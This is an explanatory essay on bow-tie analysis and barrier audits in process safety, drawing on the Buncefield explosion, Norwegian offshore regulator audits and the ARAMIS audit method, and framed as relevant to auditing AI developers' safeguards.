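# Deep audits of a single safeguard: barrier management, bow-tie analysis and the auditing of AI developers

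## What barriers, bow-tie diagrams and the two kinds of audit are

Barrier management means identifying the barriers that protect against a disaster and keeping them in working order. A barrier is a measure that detects a dangerous situation, stops it developing or limits the harm. The practice began in the oil and chemical industries and has since spread to aviation, mining, rail and nuclear power. Auditors check barriers in two ways. In a broad review they look at how an organisation manages safety across all its activities, and in a deep audit they follow one barrier from its design to its performance in practice. Anyone auditing the developers of advanced AI has the same choice, because those companies also have safety policies and depend on particular measures, usually called safeguards, to prevent catastrophic misuse. The terms are easier to learn from a simpler example, such as a petrol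 tank.

### The bow-tie of a petrol tank

As an example, a pipeline fills an upright, fixed-roof tank with petrol at up to 1,200 cubic metres an hour. The tank is 20 metres high and holds 10,000 cubic metres. The dimensions come from a worked example in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009). Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) published this guidance after a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield depot in Hertfordshire in 2005 and the vapour exploded.

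A bow-tie diagram of this tank begins with the hazard, something that can do harm but is still under control. In *Standardisation of Bow Tie Methodology and Terminology via a CCPS/EI Book*, Manton, Johnson and colleagues (2017) advise engineers to include the hazard's scale and setting in its name, so the label would read "storing 10,000 cubic metres of petrol in a tank" and not just "petrol". The top event, at the centre of the diagram, is the moment when people lose control of the hazard. For this tank, that is when petrol rises past the rim.

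The causes go on the left. A supervisor may send a delivery to a tank that has no room for it, or the pipeline's operator may raise the flow without telling the control room. Each cause must be enough to bring about the top event if no barrier exists. The failure of a barrier does not count as a cause, so a broken alarm does not belong on the left, because it puts no petrol into the tank. The consequences go on the right. For an overflowing petrol tank, they depend mainly on whether the vapour ignites. An explosion may kill people, and even without ignition the fuel may run into the soil and groundwater.

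Lines run from each cause to the top event and from there to each consequence, and the barriers sit on these lines. The first barrier on the left is a supervisor who watches a level gauge and stops the delivery at the planned height. If the level keeps rising, a high-level alarm sounds and an operator closes the inlet valve. If it rises further, a separate switch near the rim closes the valve automatically. The barriers to the right of the top event limit the harm. They are mainly the bund (a wall around the tank that holds spilt liquid) and the drains and basins beyond it.

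Below the barriers, the diagram has another layer for performance-influencing factors, which are conditions that affect whether part of a barrier works. Bow-tie manuals call the harmful ones degradation factors. For the alarm, Manton and colleagues separate a fault in the device from a failure of the person who should respond. The operator may not see the alarm, may not know what to do, or may be physically or mentally unfit to do it. Training and maintenance belong at this level because they control the factors that weaken a barrier.

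### The tests of a real barrier

Without a rule for what counts as a barrier, everything related to safety ends up on the diagram's lines. Johnson, Manton and colleagues (2018), in *Bow Ties in Risk Management*, reproduce a drilling contractor's diagram with 20 supposed barriers before the top event and 32 after it. They warn that such a diagram gives managers a false sense of security. They expect a proper rule to leave between one and five barriers on each path from a cause.

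*Bow Ties in Risk Management*, a talk by Cowley, Scanlon and colleagues (2018) on the manual of the same name, gives the usual rule that a barrier must be effective, independent and auditable. On the left side of the diagram, a barrier is effective if it can by itself stop the cause from reaching the top event. It is independent if it shares no way of failing with the other barriers. It is auditable if somebody has a means of checking that it works and a performance standard to check it against. A verifiable standard, such as a response time or a failure rate, is called a performance requirement.

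To be effective, an active barrier has to detect the problem, decide what to do and act. An inlet valve is therefore only part of a barrier (Norway's regulator calls it a barrier element), and the full barrier also needs a sensor and a decision-maker. HSE does not count a written procedure as a layer of protection, because a procedure cannot detect a hazard or act. Much of what a broad audit covers, such as policies, training and maintenance systems, supports the barriers and sits beneath them on the diagram.

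Independence is the test that people most easily misjudge when they simply count barriers. Tank 912 at Buncefield had four alarms, but three of them took their reading from the same gauge. When that gauge stuck at 3.05 on the morning of 11 December 2005, the recorded level stayed below all three alarm points while the real level kept rising. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault disables several barriers at once. The fourth alarm belonged to a separate switch, which had a different fault. Petrol began to spill at 5.37, and soon after 6.01 the vapour exploded, injuring more than 40 people. The bunds then leaked at their joints. This account comes from the Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the investigation by the two bodies that jointly regulated major-accident sites in England and Wales.

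People can also be a common cause of failure. HSE's simplest rule for risk analysts is that they may not assume that a person whose mistake starts the overfilling will respond correctly to the alarm.

### Where the diagram came from

*Bow-tie analysis* (2019), a short description from Hamburg University of Technology (TUHH), explains that the bow-tie joins two older diagrams. The left half is a fault tree, which works back from an accident to its causes, and the right half is an event tree, which works forward to the outcomes. It is uncertain who first combined them. *Driving quality and consistency in barrier management* (Boult, Rowe and McCulloch, 2020) reports a belief that engineers first called them "butterfly diagrams" and that David Gill of the chemical company ICI gave them their present name in the late 1970s. The earliest mention that most writers accept is in ICI course notes of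 1979, presented by the University of Queensland.

The bow-tie method spread after the 1988 disaster on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea. The Cullen Report on the accident criticised the industry's understanding of its hazards, and in response Shell developed the bow-tie, had software written for it and built it into its safety management. According to *Lessons Learned from Real World Application of the Bow-tie Method* (Lewis and Smith, 2010), Shell mainly wanted assurance that suitable controls were in place throughout its worldwide operations. Many other companies were using bow-ties by the end of the 1990s, and Lewis and Smith cite published examples from defence, aviation and banking. The quality of bow-ties varied a good deal. In 2018 the Center for Chemical Process Safety, part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, and Britain's Energy Institute issued a common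 manual, *Bow Ties in Risk Management*, which also responds to the criticism that the diagram makes accidents look more linear than they are.

### Two audits of one alarm

*Health and safety auditing* (2006), a practitioner's teaching page, distinguishes vertical audits from horizontal ones. A vertical audit traces one subject through every element of the safety management system. A horizontal audit looks at many items within one part of the system. Both are ways of sampling, because no audit can examine everything. A broad review is a horizontal audit of one or more management processes across the whole organisation. A deep audit is a vertical audit of one barrier through design, operation, testing, maintenance and change. It goes further than the teaching page's version because the auditor examines the equipment and the people as well as the management system around them.

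Suppose both kinds of auditor visit the 20-metre tank and want to check its high-level alarm. The broad reviewer asks for the site's maintenance policy, checks that a responsible manager has approved it, and samples work orders for pumps, valves, gauges and alarms to see whether staff did the work when the policy required it. The sample may not include the tank's alarm, but this reviewer is well placed to notice if staff are neglecting tests across the site.

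The deep auditor starts by asking at what level the alarm must sound. In HSE's worked example that level is 19.72 metres, and the auditor can recalculate it. The tank holds 500 cubic metres per metre of height. The automatic shut-off needs two minutes to stop the flow, in which time 40 cubic metres come in and the level rises by 8 centimetres, so the switch belongs at 19.92 metres. The operator needs five minutes to respond to the alarm, in which time 100 cubic metres come in and the level rises by 20 centimetres, so the alarm belongs 20 centimetres below the switch.

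The auditor can test each input to that sum against the actual tank, including the flow rate and the height at which damage begins. Shortly before the Buncefield explosion, the flow in one pipeline rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without the supervisors' knowledge. A margin that allows five minutes at the lower rate allows about three at the higher. In HSE's second example, the same tank has a floating roof inside, which strikes a stiffening spar when the petrol reaches 19.5 metres. If a company fitted such a roof without changing the old settings, both the alarm and the shut-off would operate after the damage had begun.

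The five minutes allowed for the operator's response also need checking. HSE divides a response into observing the alarm, diagnosing the problem, planning what to do and acting. Acting may mean radioing a colleague to walk across the site and turn a valve by hand. The company in HSE's third example ran timed emergency exercises and settled on ten minutes for all its tanks. That would be too slow for the first tank, which has room for 140 cubic metres between the alarm at 19.72 metres and the rim. At full flow, that space fills in seven minutes, so if the automatic switch also failed, petrol would overflow for three minutes before anyone stopped it. A deep auditor would ask for the exercise records or have the night shift run the exercise again.

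The last question is when and how somebody last tested the sensor. An alarm that rarely sounds can develop a fault that nobody notices until it is needed. If such hidden faults arise at a rate λ and tests come at intervals of T, a fault goes undiscovered for half an interval on average, and the probability that the sensor has failed when the petrol reaches it is roughly λT/2. (HSE's full formula adds the time for repairs.) Testing half as often doubles that probability. The formula holds only if the test finds every dangerous fault, which is why HSE wants end-to-end tests before and after maintenance, with real liquid at the sensor where practicable and with the valve actually closing.

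Even after a good result, HSE lets analysts assume no better than one failure in every ten demands for the whole chain of sensor, signal, operator and valve, unless the alarm meets a formal engineering standard.

### Document, process, function

An auditor can establish that a document exists, that people follow the process it describes, or that the barrier performs its function. Establishing one of these does not establish the others, as the switch on Tank 912 shows.

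The switch was triggered when the tank's floating lid rose and lifted a weight. A technician could test the alarm circuit without any petrol near the switch by raising a lever on the outside. The lever had to be horizontal for the switch to work normally. Lowering it disabled the switch, because the manufacturer had designed the same device to detect low levels in other tanks. A padlock was meant to hold the lever horizontal, but the maintenance contractor's staff apparently thought it was there to prevent tampering and did not fit it. After each test, the lever was therefore either left in the lowered position or free to drop into it.

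The site's operator had filed a safety report with the regulator, and head office had supplied a manual that, in the Competent Authority's judgement, might well have prevented the accident if the site had put it into practice. Staff also followed part of the process and tested the switch periodically. But the test itself left the switch disabled, so a reviewer who confirmed that the tests were on schedule would have been wrong to infer that the switch worked.

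The Competent Authority said the auditors had concentrated on whether systems were in place and "did not check whether they were being used or were effective." The investigators made this judgement after the fact, with four years to work and a criminal case to prepare. A deep audit would not necessarily have done better. Nobody on the site or at the contractor understood the padlock, so an auditor who relied on interviews would have misunderstood it too. To find the fault, an auditor would have had to go back to the manufacturer's design, or lift the weight after a routine test to see whether the alarm still sounded.

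A broad review could have found problems at Buncefield that a deep audit of this one switch would have missed. The neighbouring Tank 911 had run for at least nine months without such a switch. The gauge on Tank 912 had stuck 14 times in the months before the explosion, and the site's defect log did not record this. An independent audit in 2004 had raised the issue of the competence of those who oversee contractors, which was close to the main problem, but the company seems to have done little about it.

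Assurance is justified confidence that a barrier will work when needed. A clean broad review is evidence about how a site looks after its equipment in general, while a clean deep audit is evidence about a single barrier, such as one alarm on one tank. So for any given hazard, one has to ask which audit changes one's confidence more and what that confidence is about.

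## Norway's barrier rules and how the regulator audits against them

Norway's Management Regulations have contained a general requirement for barriers since 2002. Section 5 requires an oil or gas company to be able to tell which parts of its barriers are impaired or not working. The regulator was called the Petroleum Safety Authority (PSA) until January 2024, when it became the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority, or Havtil. It carries out some deep audits, but much of its supervision is closer to a broad review. The regulations give some support to the common view that it prefers deep audits to checklists.

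### Section 4 and Section 5

Companies took time to put Section 5 into practice, and in 2011 PSA issued a memorandum to explain it. PSA revised the text in 2013 and again in 2017, after finding in its audits that companies concentrated on equipment and paid little attention to what people contribute to a barrier. The 2017 version, *Principles for barrier management in the petroleum industry*, is known as the Barrier Memorandum.

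The memorandum separates two duties. Section 4 requires companies to choose safe and robust solutions, so that dangerous situations seldom arise. Section 5 covers barriers, which must work when such a situation arises anyway. A platform's steel structure belongs mainly under Section 4, because nothing on the platform could operate without it. But if a ship strikes the platform, the same structure must stand long enough for people to leave, which makes it a barrier element. The classification therefore depends on the accident being considered, and PSA tells companies to begin with the specific accidents that could happen in each area of an installation.

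Section 5 requires barriers to be independent of one another. According to Havtil's guidelines to the section, a single fault or incident should not be able to impair several important barriers. The stuck gauge at Buncefield did impair several. Companies must set verifiable requirements for aspects of performance such as the capacity, reliability and load resistance of barrier elements. They must also restore a missing or weakened barrier or compensate for it.

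An auditor can test some of this before a plant starts up. Havtil (2026) examined Fram Sør, a field development in its early phase, and found that the process safety system was not independent of the process control system.

### Reducing the pressure in a leaking segment

PSA arranges each barrier as a hierarchy. The barrier function is at the top, followed by any necessary sub-functions, the barrier elements, the performance requirements for each element, and the performance-influencing factors.

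The memorandum's main example starts with the function of reducing the risk of an explosion. One sub-function is to make gas leaks smaller and shorter. To do this, the crew and equipment must detect the leak, isolate the leaking segment of the plant and reduce the pressure in it. When detectors register gas, the system automatically disconnects ignition sources and shuts down production. The control-room operator can then start the pressure relief by hand from a panel. Valves open, and the gas flows from the segment through a drum to the flare stack.

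PSA identifies the barrier elements by asking "who does what with which equipment". The technical elements are the equipment, namely the push buttons, the fire and gas logic, the valves and the route to the flare. The operator is the organisational element, and the operator's actions to start the pressure relief are the operational element. If the system released the pressure automatically, there would be only technical elements.

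Barrier elements need three properties. Functionality is the effect an element has on the course of events. Integrity is its ability to be in place and intact at all times. Robustness is its ability to cope with conditions somewhat different from those the designers intended, and to survive the accident itself. Performance requirements express these properties in terms an auditor can check. PSA sets no figures for the pressure-relief example, because they depend on the site and on the most serious incident the barrier has to handle.

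For the valves, a functionality requirement could state how far the pressure must fall and in how many minutes. An integrity requirement could set the largest acceptable share of failed tests. Robustness is harder to test because routine tests take place under normal conditions. *Mangler dokumentasjon for nødstenging på Snorre A* (Teige, 2026) reports that certain emergency shutdown valves on the Snorre A platform need hydraulic pressure to close, and that Havtil found the lines and tanks supplying it had no protection against the loads of a fire or explosion. If a fire damaged that supply, a valve that had passed every routine test could stay open.

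For the operator, functionality means competence in this task, and integrity means that a competent person is available whenever gas leaks. Robustness means that trained deputies can take over. PSA warns that attending a course is not always enough evidence and that companies must also assess what people have learned.

For the operator's actions, the memorandum suggests response times, criteria for when to act, and rules for communication. It gives an example from site security, where guards must verify an alarm and notify the police within two minutes. A company could write the requirement for pressure relief the same way, and an auditor could then time the operator in a drill.

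The last items are the performance-influencing factors, which are age and maintenance for the valves, workload and screen design for the operator, and training, noise and the quality of procedures for the actions. One engineering discipline may look after a valve, another its instruments and a third the pipe it sits on, and PSA has learned from experience to expect problems at the boundaries between them. An audit that checks one discipline at a time could miss these problems even if it finds each discipline in order.

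### Why a procedure is not a barrier element

The memorandum states that a procedure cannot in itself be a barrier element, though PSA accepts that it can be a useful aid. (HSE takes a similar view of written procedures in Britain.) A safe job analysis, in which a crew goes through the risks of a task before starting it, does not count either. If anything that might help to prevent an accident counted as a barrier, it would be difficult to define verifiable performance requirements, so PSA reserves the term for elements with a specific role in carrying out the barrier function.

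This limits what a review of policies can establish. An auditor who reads the procedure for pressure relief and finds it clear, up to date and properly approved has checked one performance-influencing factor for one of the three kinds of element in PSA's hierarchy. The valves may still be stuck, and the operator on the night shift may still respond too slowly.

Documents still matter, because the performance requirements have to be written somewhere. If no document states how quickly the operator must act, a deep auditor who times the response has nothing to compare the result with. A reviewer can find that gap by reading the policies alone. Havtil (2026) reported gaps of this sort after a 2026 audit of the Hammerfest LNG plant, which found deficiencies in how Equinor, Norway's largest oil company, had established and described its operational barrier elements.

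### What the regulator's audits look like

The Barrier Memorandum is addressed to companies. It adds no requirements to the regulations and says that PSA will base its audits on the regulations. It does not rank methods of auditing. Its most relevant advice is that companies should verify their own barriers by testing and inspecting equipment, holding drills for personnel and learning from real alarms. A deep auditor would want all of this evidence, but PSA does not promise to collect it.

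The Norwegian government has described the regulator's approach in nearly the opposite way. In November 2018 Anniken Hauglie, the minister responsible for PSA, wrote that the authorities had relied on detailed audits in the early 1980s but later moved away from them. They wanted companies to take responsibility for following up their own activities, and the regulator now worked mainly "at an overarching, systemic level". Her letter is part of a critical investigation by the Office of the Auditor General (2019), which examines public bodies for the Norwegian parliament. According to the investigation, PSA uses "audit" to mean a planned review of part of a company's management system, and "verification" to mean a physical, on-site examination of whether conditions comply with the regulations. PSA could carry out either without the other.

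So the claim about deep audits is at best half right. A review of a management system can be more than a checklist, but it is still a broad review if it examines only the system.

The published audits cover varied subjects. Of the ten listed on one page of PSA's *Audit reports*, from around 2022, PSA filed one under barrier management. Four concern the working environment, and others deal with electrical equipment or emergency preparedness. Most of the audits are of Equinor (called Statoil until 2018), which, according to the Auditor General, accounts for over 70 per cent of Norway's petroleum activity.

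Havtil reports two kinds of finding. A non-conformity is a breach of the regulations that the auditors can prove. An improvement point is a suspected breach that they lack the information to prove.

The audit of Statoil on 22 August 2017 was a broad, one-day review of how the company managed and followed up its barriers. Havtil lists two non-conformities, one in barrier management for facilities in operation and the other in training, drills and the monitoring of barrier elements. It also lists three improvement points, which concern the identification of operational barrier elements and their performance requirements, missing information about incidents, and the handling of non-conformities. These weaknesses could affect every Statoil platform, but none of the findings identifies a particular valve or alarm that would have failed.

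An audit of Snorre A in April 2018 was narrower, covering only flexible risers (the pipes that bring oil and gas up to the platform) and the pressure safety and emergency shutdown systems. Dean's *Audit of Equinor* lists three non-conformities, including one in the follow-up of the emergency shutdown valves.

Many audits fall between these two. In 2016 PSA audited barrier management on the Kvitebjørn platform, and Offshore Energy's *Offshore safety watchdog probes barrier management on Statoil’s Kvitebjørn* (2016) reported non-conformities in the design loads for fire, the pressure control equipment, the number of alarms in the control room and the transfer of experience. Havtil returned in November 2025 to look at selected safety functions and recorded seven non-conformities, including deficiencies in overpressure protection and in the independence of the emergency shutdown system. The 2016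 audit was nominally about management but produced findings about hardware, so an audit's title is a poor guide to its depth.

### Firewater, valves and fire doors

Firewater systems are the clearest example of what the more detailed audits find. When detectors confirm a fire or gas leak, pumps start and valves release water over the area. Since 1978, Norwegian rules have required water to reach the farthest nozzle within 30 seconds of the confirmed signal, including the time the pump takes to start.

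Valemon is an unmanned gas platform that Equinor controls from Bergen. In March 2026 auditors visited the onshore control room and reviewed the platform's records. Havtil's *Tilsyn med Valemon* (2026) reports response times of 32, 40 and 33 seconds in three areas. At Gullfaks A in November 2025, Havtil found two systems that took 40 seconds to respond. Audits of Gudrun in 2025 and of Troll C had the same result.

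In these cases the company's own tests had already measured the delay, and the company had granted itself an internal exemption. At Valemon and Gullfaks A, Havtil added the judgement that an internal exemption does not remove a breach of the regulations. Someone reading the test reports carefully at a desk could have reached the same conclusion, but they needed to compare the measured time with the required one. A reviewer who only asked whether Equinor had a process for handling exemptions would have found that it did, and could have missed the breach.

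After its audits showed that compliance varied, Havtil asked the operators about every fixed installation on the Norwegian shelf except simple ones without accommodation. *Brannvannforsyning og fastmonterte anlegg for brannbekjempelse* (Rundell), Havtil's report on the replies, found that 47 of 69 installations did not meet the 30-second requirement for all their systems. The causes were mainly in the design, such as large pipes that take time to fill and valves far from the area they protect.

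Even that figure may be too low. Several systems can supply one fire area, and in a real fire they all have to start together. Rundell describes a case where every system met the limit when the crew tested it alone but exceeded it when the crew released them all at once. The performance requirement was sound, but most operators had not recorded response times in a combined test, so their results did not show how quickly the systems would respond in a real fire.

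The count of non-conformities at Valemon gives a misleading impression of the firewater system. Water arriving two seconds late in one area contributed to a non-conformity, but Havtil mentioned only under "other comments" that four of the nine valves that release the water had failed a test in November 2025. Equinor replaced the soft parts in all nine valves, and they passed a retest. In February 2026, two of the four failed again. Equinor then replaced their solenoids (the electromagnets that trigger the valves) and shortened the test interval to six weeks, and in March all nine worked. The sequence of results was more informative than the latest one, because an auditor who had seen only the successful retest after November would have gained confidence in two valves that failed again in February.

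The Valemon report also shows that a schedule can include the required number of tests and still be inadequate. Valves protecting a separator from excess pressure needed two tests a year to be reliable enough. Equinor tested them once a year under each of two programmes, but the two tests fell close together, so up to ten months could pass without one. If hidden faults arise at a rate of λ a month, the average probability of a hidden fault is about 3λ with tests six months apart. With gaps of ten months and two months, it is (10² + 2²)/(2 × 12) × λ, or about 4.3λ, which is 44 per cent higher for the same number of tests. Only one of the two programmes measured how fast the valves responded, so a valve that had become slow but still worked could go unnoticed for a year, and the average probability of that kind of fault is 6λ.

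Schedules can also fail to show that a test was missed. In December 2022 Gullfaks A reported that staff had not carried out some yearly function tests of safety-critical valves, partly because of how the maintenance system handled cancelled and postponed tests. According to Havtil, Equinor's own inquiry found missed tests on other installations too.

Some faults were visible only on the platform. The November 2025 audit of Gullfaks A included function tests and an inspection on board. The inspectors found holes in a fire wall and two defective fire doors, one of which stood open and did not close by itself. The maintenance system had no open report on either door, so someone reviewing only the maintenance records would have had no reason to ask about them.

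The most recent of these audits covers the same subject as PSA's example. In September 2026 Havtil inspected Ivar Aasen, a platform run by another company, Aker BP. *Fant mangler i brannvernet på Ivar Aasen* (Teige, 2026) reported on 1 December that the platform had 13 places where oil or gas could be shut in with neither automatic pressure relief nor passive fire protection, and that nobody had calculated how long the equipment there would last in a fire. Around the connection to a new field, safety-critical heating cables had no power, and temporary insulation stood in places where the plans assumed fire protection. Aker BP's own decision documents had made both the heating cables and the fire protection conditions for starting production, which began in the spring. The documents correctly identified what the plant needed but did not reliably describe its actual condition.

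Some detailed audits find little. In March 2026, Havtil audited structures and maritime systems on Norne, a production ship, and recorded one non-conformity, in the ballast system (Havtil, 2026).

### The Auditor General's investigation

The Auditor General's office examined PSA's supervision from 2013 to 2017 through four cases: the Goliat platform, the drilling rig Songa Endurance, and the onshore plants at Nyhamna and Mongstad. It concluded that supervision had a limited effect on the companies in these cases.

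Mongstad comes closest to a test of the broad review. PSA knew that the plant had repeated gas leaks, some serious, and a large maintenance backlog, but in 2016 it audited the maintenance system without verifying conditions at the plant. Later that year the plant had another serious gas leak, and the investigation found several breaches of the regulations that had contributed directly to it. The Auditor General called PSA's choice "reprehensible", the mildest of the office's four grades of criticism, and acknowledged that Equinor had known more about the problems than it told PSA. That partly excuses PSA, but it is also a reason to inspect the plant, since an audit that relies on what a company presents will miss whatever the company leaves out.

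The weakness at Goliat, which the Italian company Eni operated, was in how PSA followed up its audits. Between 2012 and 2017 the audits repeatedly recorded poor control of ignition sources (equipment that could set fire to leaking gas). PSA still allowed the platform to start up in January 2016 on conditions, but did not check that they were met. Equinor, a partner in the field, had reviewed the platform and found great uncertainty about how much work remained, but PSA did not ask for the report. Eni said it had corrected the breaches when it had not. PSA inspected again and ordered production to stop only in autumn 2017, after somebody reported a concern about the electrical system.

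A serious well-control incident occurred on Songa Endurance in 2016, one of five serious incidents since 2004 in which Equinor was the operator and many of the underlying causes were the same. PSA had ordered the company to deal with these causes but had not done enough to check that it did. The investigation's summary contains little about Nyhamna alone, but it includes the plant in a favourable finding that PSA generally followed up the incidents companies reported.

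The reply came from the minister, Hauglie, not from PSA. She defended system-level supervision and argued that the four cases were unusually demanding and did not represent PSA's work as a whole. She accepted that PSA might need to be clearer in its use of sanctions and to check, based on risk, that companies had corrected breaches and obeyed orders. The Auditor General answered that it had deliberately chosen facilities with a particular need for supervision, and that PSA had followed them more closely than usual.

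The four cases were chosen for their difficulty, so they cannot show how often a system audit misses a serious fault. But they are also the cases in which one would most expect a regulator to check more than the documents, and PSA had access to the warning signs. A deeper audit might well have helped at Mongstad, but at Goliat it would have changed little unless PSA had also gone back to see whether Eni had done the work.

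In more recent audits, Havtil has also checked whether companies dealt with earlier non-conformities as they had reported. At Norne in April 2024, it checked certain earlier non-conformities and found two that Equinor had not fully addressed as reported. The audit also found serious breaches, and Havtil issued an order. At Gullfaks A in 2025, Havtil checked two earlier non-conformities and found that Equinor had handled both as reported.

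### Barrier tests and accidents

It is harder to tell whether barrier management prevents accidents. The Auditor General noted that there had been no major accident within PSA's area of responsibility since 1985, although there had been deaths and many incidents that could have become major accidents. The barrier requirement cannot explain that record by itself, because it did not exist for the first 17 of those years. Major accidents are also so rare that a few decades without one are weak evidence about the effect of any one rule.

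The best source of data is the annual survey *Trends in risk level in the petroleum activity*, usually known by its Norwegian initials, RNNP. It tracks indicators of safety and the working environment, including how selected barrier elements perform. In its memorandum, PSA concludes from the survey that certain installations have failed year after year to meet the industry's standards for some of these elements, and that there are large differences between companies and between installations. PSA also reports that reviews of safety-critical failures traced a considerable proportion of them, directly or indirectly, to poor maintenance.

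These findings link the management of barriers to their condition, but they do not show that barriers in poor condition lead to more accidents. That would require evidence that installations with poor test results later have more leaks and fires than similar installations with good results. The differences between installations make this comparison possible, but the memorandum does not include it. Its list of disasters in which barriers failed, including Piper Alpha and Deepwater Horizon, is not a substitute because it leaves out installations where barriers were just as weak and no accident followed.

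The effect of the audits is no better established. The ministry had judged PSA's influence largely by what companies said at annual meetings, and Hauglie agreed with the Auditor General that this was inadequate. She named RNNP as one source of better evidence but conceded that it gives a simplified picture.

Barrier statistics also depend on what companies count as a failure. Over five years, pressure-relief valves at Gullfaks A had failed tests at a rate well above the guideline, but Equinor had not shortened the test interval. The auditors learned that staff sorted valves that did badly in a test into "sick" and "dead", left the sick ones out when calculating the failure rate, and called the remaining data quality-assured.

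## How an audit is built on a bow-tie diagram

PSA's memorandum describes what a barrier consists of but contains no procedure for auditing one. Delft University of Technology developed such a procedure between 2002 and 2004 as part of ARAMIS, a European research project led by INERIS, the French institute for industrial risk. The project aimed to help companies and authorities apply the Seveso II Directive, then the European Union's law on sites with large amounts of dangerous substances. *The development of an audit technique* (2006), by Guldenmund, Hale and colleagues, presents the audit.

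Chemical plants already had plenty of audits, mostly of their management systems. For *Is it time, in the process industry, to question the limits of audits?*, Le Coze and Dupré (2012) interviewed staff about these audits, mainly at chemical companies. Interviewees said people had learned what to answer to satisfy an auditor. Safety specialists complained that auditors checked whether pedestrian crossings were visible when they should have been checking a sensor on the process. An audit that starts from a bow-tie directs the auditor to safeguards such as that sensor.

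### Choosing the accidents and the barriers

An ARAMIS audit begins with a bow-tie without barriers. Analysts list the equipment that holds dangerous substances and consider twelve kinds of top event, such as a breach, a collapse or an explosion. The method, which Salvi and Debray explain in *ARAMIS* (2006), supplies a generic fault tree of the most common causes of each event, and the analysts delete those that do not apply to the plant. They ignore probabilities at this stage and assume that no barrier works. Otherwise they might leave out a cause that seems unlikely only because a barrier prevents it.

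The analysts then go along each branch and ask whether anything avoids, prevents, controls or limits the event. *ARAMIS project* (De Dianous and Fiévez, 2006) advises keeping a cause on the diagram even when the plant's layout rules it out. In its example, a vessel stands too far from an unloading area for a fire there to heat it. If the company later moves the unloading area, the cause is still on the diagram, and somebody may notice that distance no longer protects the vessel.

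A barrier stays on the diagram only if it is effective and responds before the accident has developed too far. The analysts also give it a level of confidence, which expresses its reliability in powers of ten. A barrier with a level of 2 fails about once in 100 demands, and one with a level of 3 about once in 1,000.

Next, the auditors sort the barriers by who or what detects the problem, diagnoses it and acts. *ARAMIS* (De Dianous, Vallee and colleagues, 2004), the project's final report to the French environment ministry, does this for a reactor that makes chlorine dioxide, a toxic gas. A watertight basin under the reactor needs no detection. A relief valve performs all three steps mechanically, an automatic system shuts the process down when the level or pressure is too high, and an emergency stop needs a person to press it. ARAMIS has eleven such types. Barriers of the same type depend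 on the same management activities, so auditors can examine a few and draw some conclusions about the others.

### Following a barrier through its life

The auditors follow a barrier through design, installation, use, maintenance and improvement, and ask which management processes keep it working. ARAMIS has seven such processes and adds safety culture, which the project measured with an employee questionnaire. The table also gives the weights that Duijm (2017) reports in *SafetyBarrierManager, a software tool to perform risk analysis using ARAMIS's principles*. A higher weight means a weakness in the process does more damage to the barrier.

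| Management process | What the auditor checks | Weight for a hardware barrier | Weight for a person's trained response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability of staff | Enough people during holidays and busy periods | 0% | 58% |
| Competence | Selection and training | 0% | 72% |
| Commitment and conflict resolution | Attitude to the task, and how managers settle competing demands | 0% | 20% |
| Communication and coordination | Contact between people in emergencies and during repair work | 0% | 50% |
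| Procedures and goals | Whether the rules suit the task and staff know them | 0% | 18% |
| Design, purchase and installation | Specifications, controls and displays, spare parts | 43% | 0% |
| Inspection and maintenance | Tests, calibration and repairs | 17% | 0% |
| Safety culture | Employees' answers to the questionnaire | 0% | 15% |

Procedures, which are the easiest item to review from a desk, have a quarter of the weight of competence.

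Each process has its own audit protocol. For maintenance, the auditors start from the plant's risk analysis and its inventory of barriers. They check how staff plan the maintenance, keep the documents traceable and arrange the people, methods and spare parts. Then they check how staff carry out tests, plan and do repairs, and record and evaluate the results. Repairs follow a fixed order: staff isolate the equipment, verify the isolation, do the work, verify again and restart. Technicians at Buncefield needed something like that second verification, because their test left the high-level switch disabled.

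The weights imply that a hardware barrier does not depend on anyone's competence, but the switch at Buncefield plainly did. The protocol lets auditors who want more detail treat each maintenance step as a task and examine it as if it were a human barrier. They ask whether the technician understood the device, had clear instructions and had enough time. If a test requires a shutdown and the production manager wants to postpone the test, they look at who settles the conflict and how.

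The emergency stop on the chlorine dioxide reactor shows how such an audit could proceed. Its function is to limit the size of the pool after a leak. For the design stage, an auditor would compare the time an operator needs to reach the button with the rate at which the pool grows. To check the installation, the auditor would ask for a test showing that the button closes the right valves. For use, the auditor would ask, for example, whether anyone on duty at night can recognise a leak and whether operators expect trouble for stopping production unnecessarily. For maintenance, the auditor would check when the whole chain was last tested and whether anything has been repaired since. If somebody has pressed the button outside a test, the auditor would finally ask what the company learned from it.

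### From the audit score to a failure rate

ARAMIS's developers wanted the audit to list weaknesses and also to correct the reliability that analysts had assumed for each barrier. In the 2004 version, auditors gave each management process one of three grades. If the process was present, documented and working, the barrier kept its level of confidence, which is its reliability rating. Some omissions in the documents or the work lowered the rating by one level, and missing significant parts of the process lowered it by two. Each level changes the expected failure rate by a factor of ten, so a barrier that analysts expected to fail once in 1,000 demands would be rated as failing once in ten if significant parts were missing.

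Duijm, one of the audit's developers, describes a finer scale that he and Goossens published in 2006. Each process *i* receives a rating *S* between 0 and 1 and has a weight *B* for the type of barrier. The best failure probability that the design allows, *P*(design), then becomes

*P*(operational) = *P*(design)^*x*, where *x* = 1 − Σ (1 − *S*ᵢ) *B*ᵢ.

In his example, a relief valve should fail once in 1,000 demands. The site scores 80 per cent for maintenance and 100 per cent for design and purchase. Multiplying the shortfall of 0.2 by the weight of 0.17 gives 0.034, so *x* is 0.966 and the failure probability rises to 1.26 in 1,000. The failure probability rises more for barriers that rely on people. At the same site, the probability that somebody fails to add water when the reactor's mixer stops rises from 2 per cent to about 6 per cent. With all the barriers adjusted, the expected frequency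 of the worst outcome, a burst vessel, doubles.

The formula gives unrealistic results for sites with low scores. If a site fails every requirement for buying, installing and maintaining equipment, *x* for the relief valve falls only to 0.4, which still gives the valve about a 94 per cent chance of working. Real equipment can do much worse. At Valemon, four of the nine firewater valves failed a single test. For a person's trained response, the formula is too pessimistic, because the weights add up to 233 per cent. A score of 50 per cent on every item makes *x* negative and the failure "probability" greater than one, which can only be read as the barrier having no effect. The formula is reasonable for comparing fairly good sites, but its results should not be read as measured failure rates.

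### The trials and the trade-off

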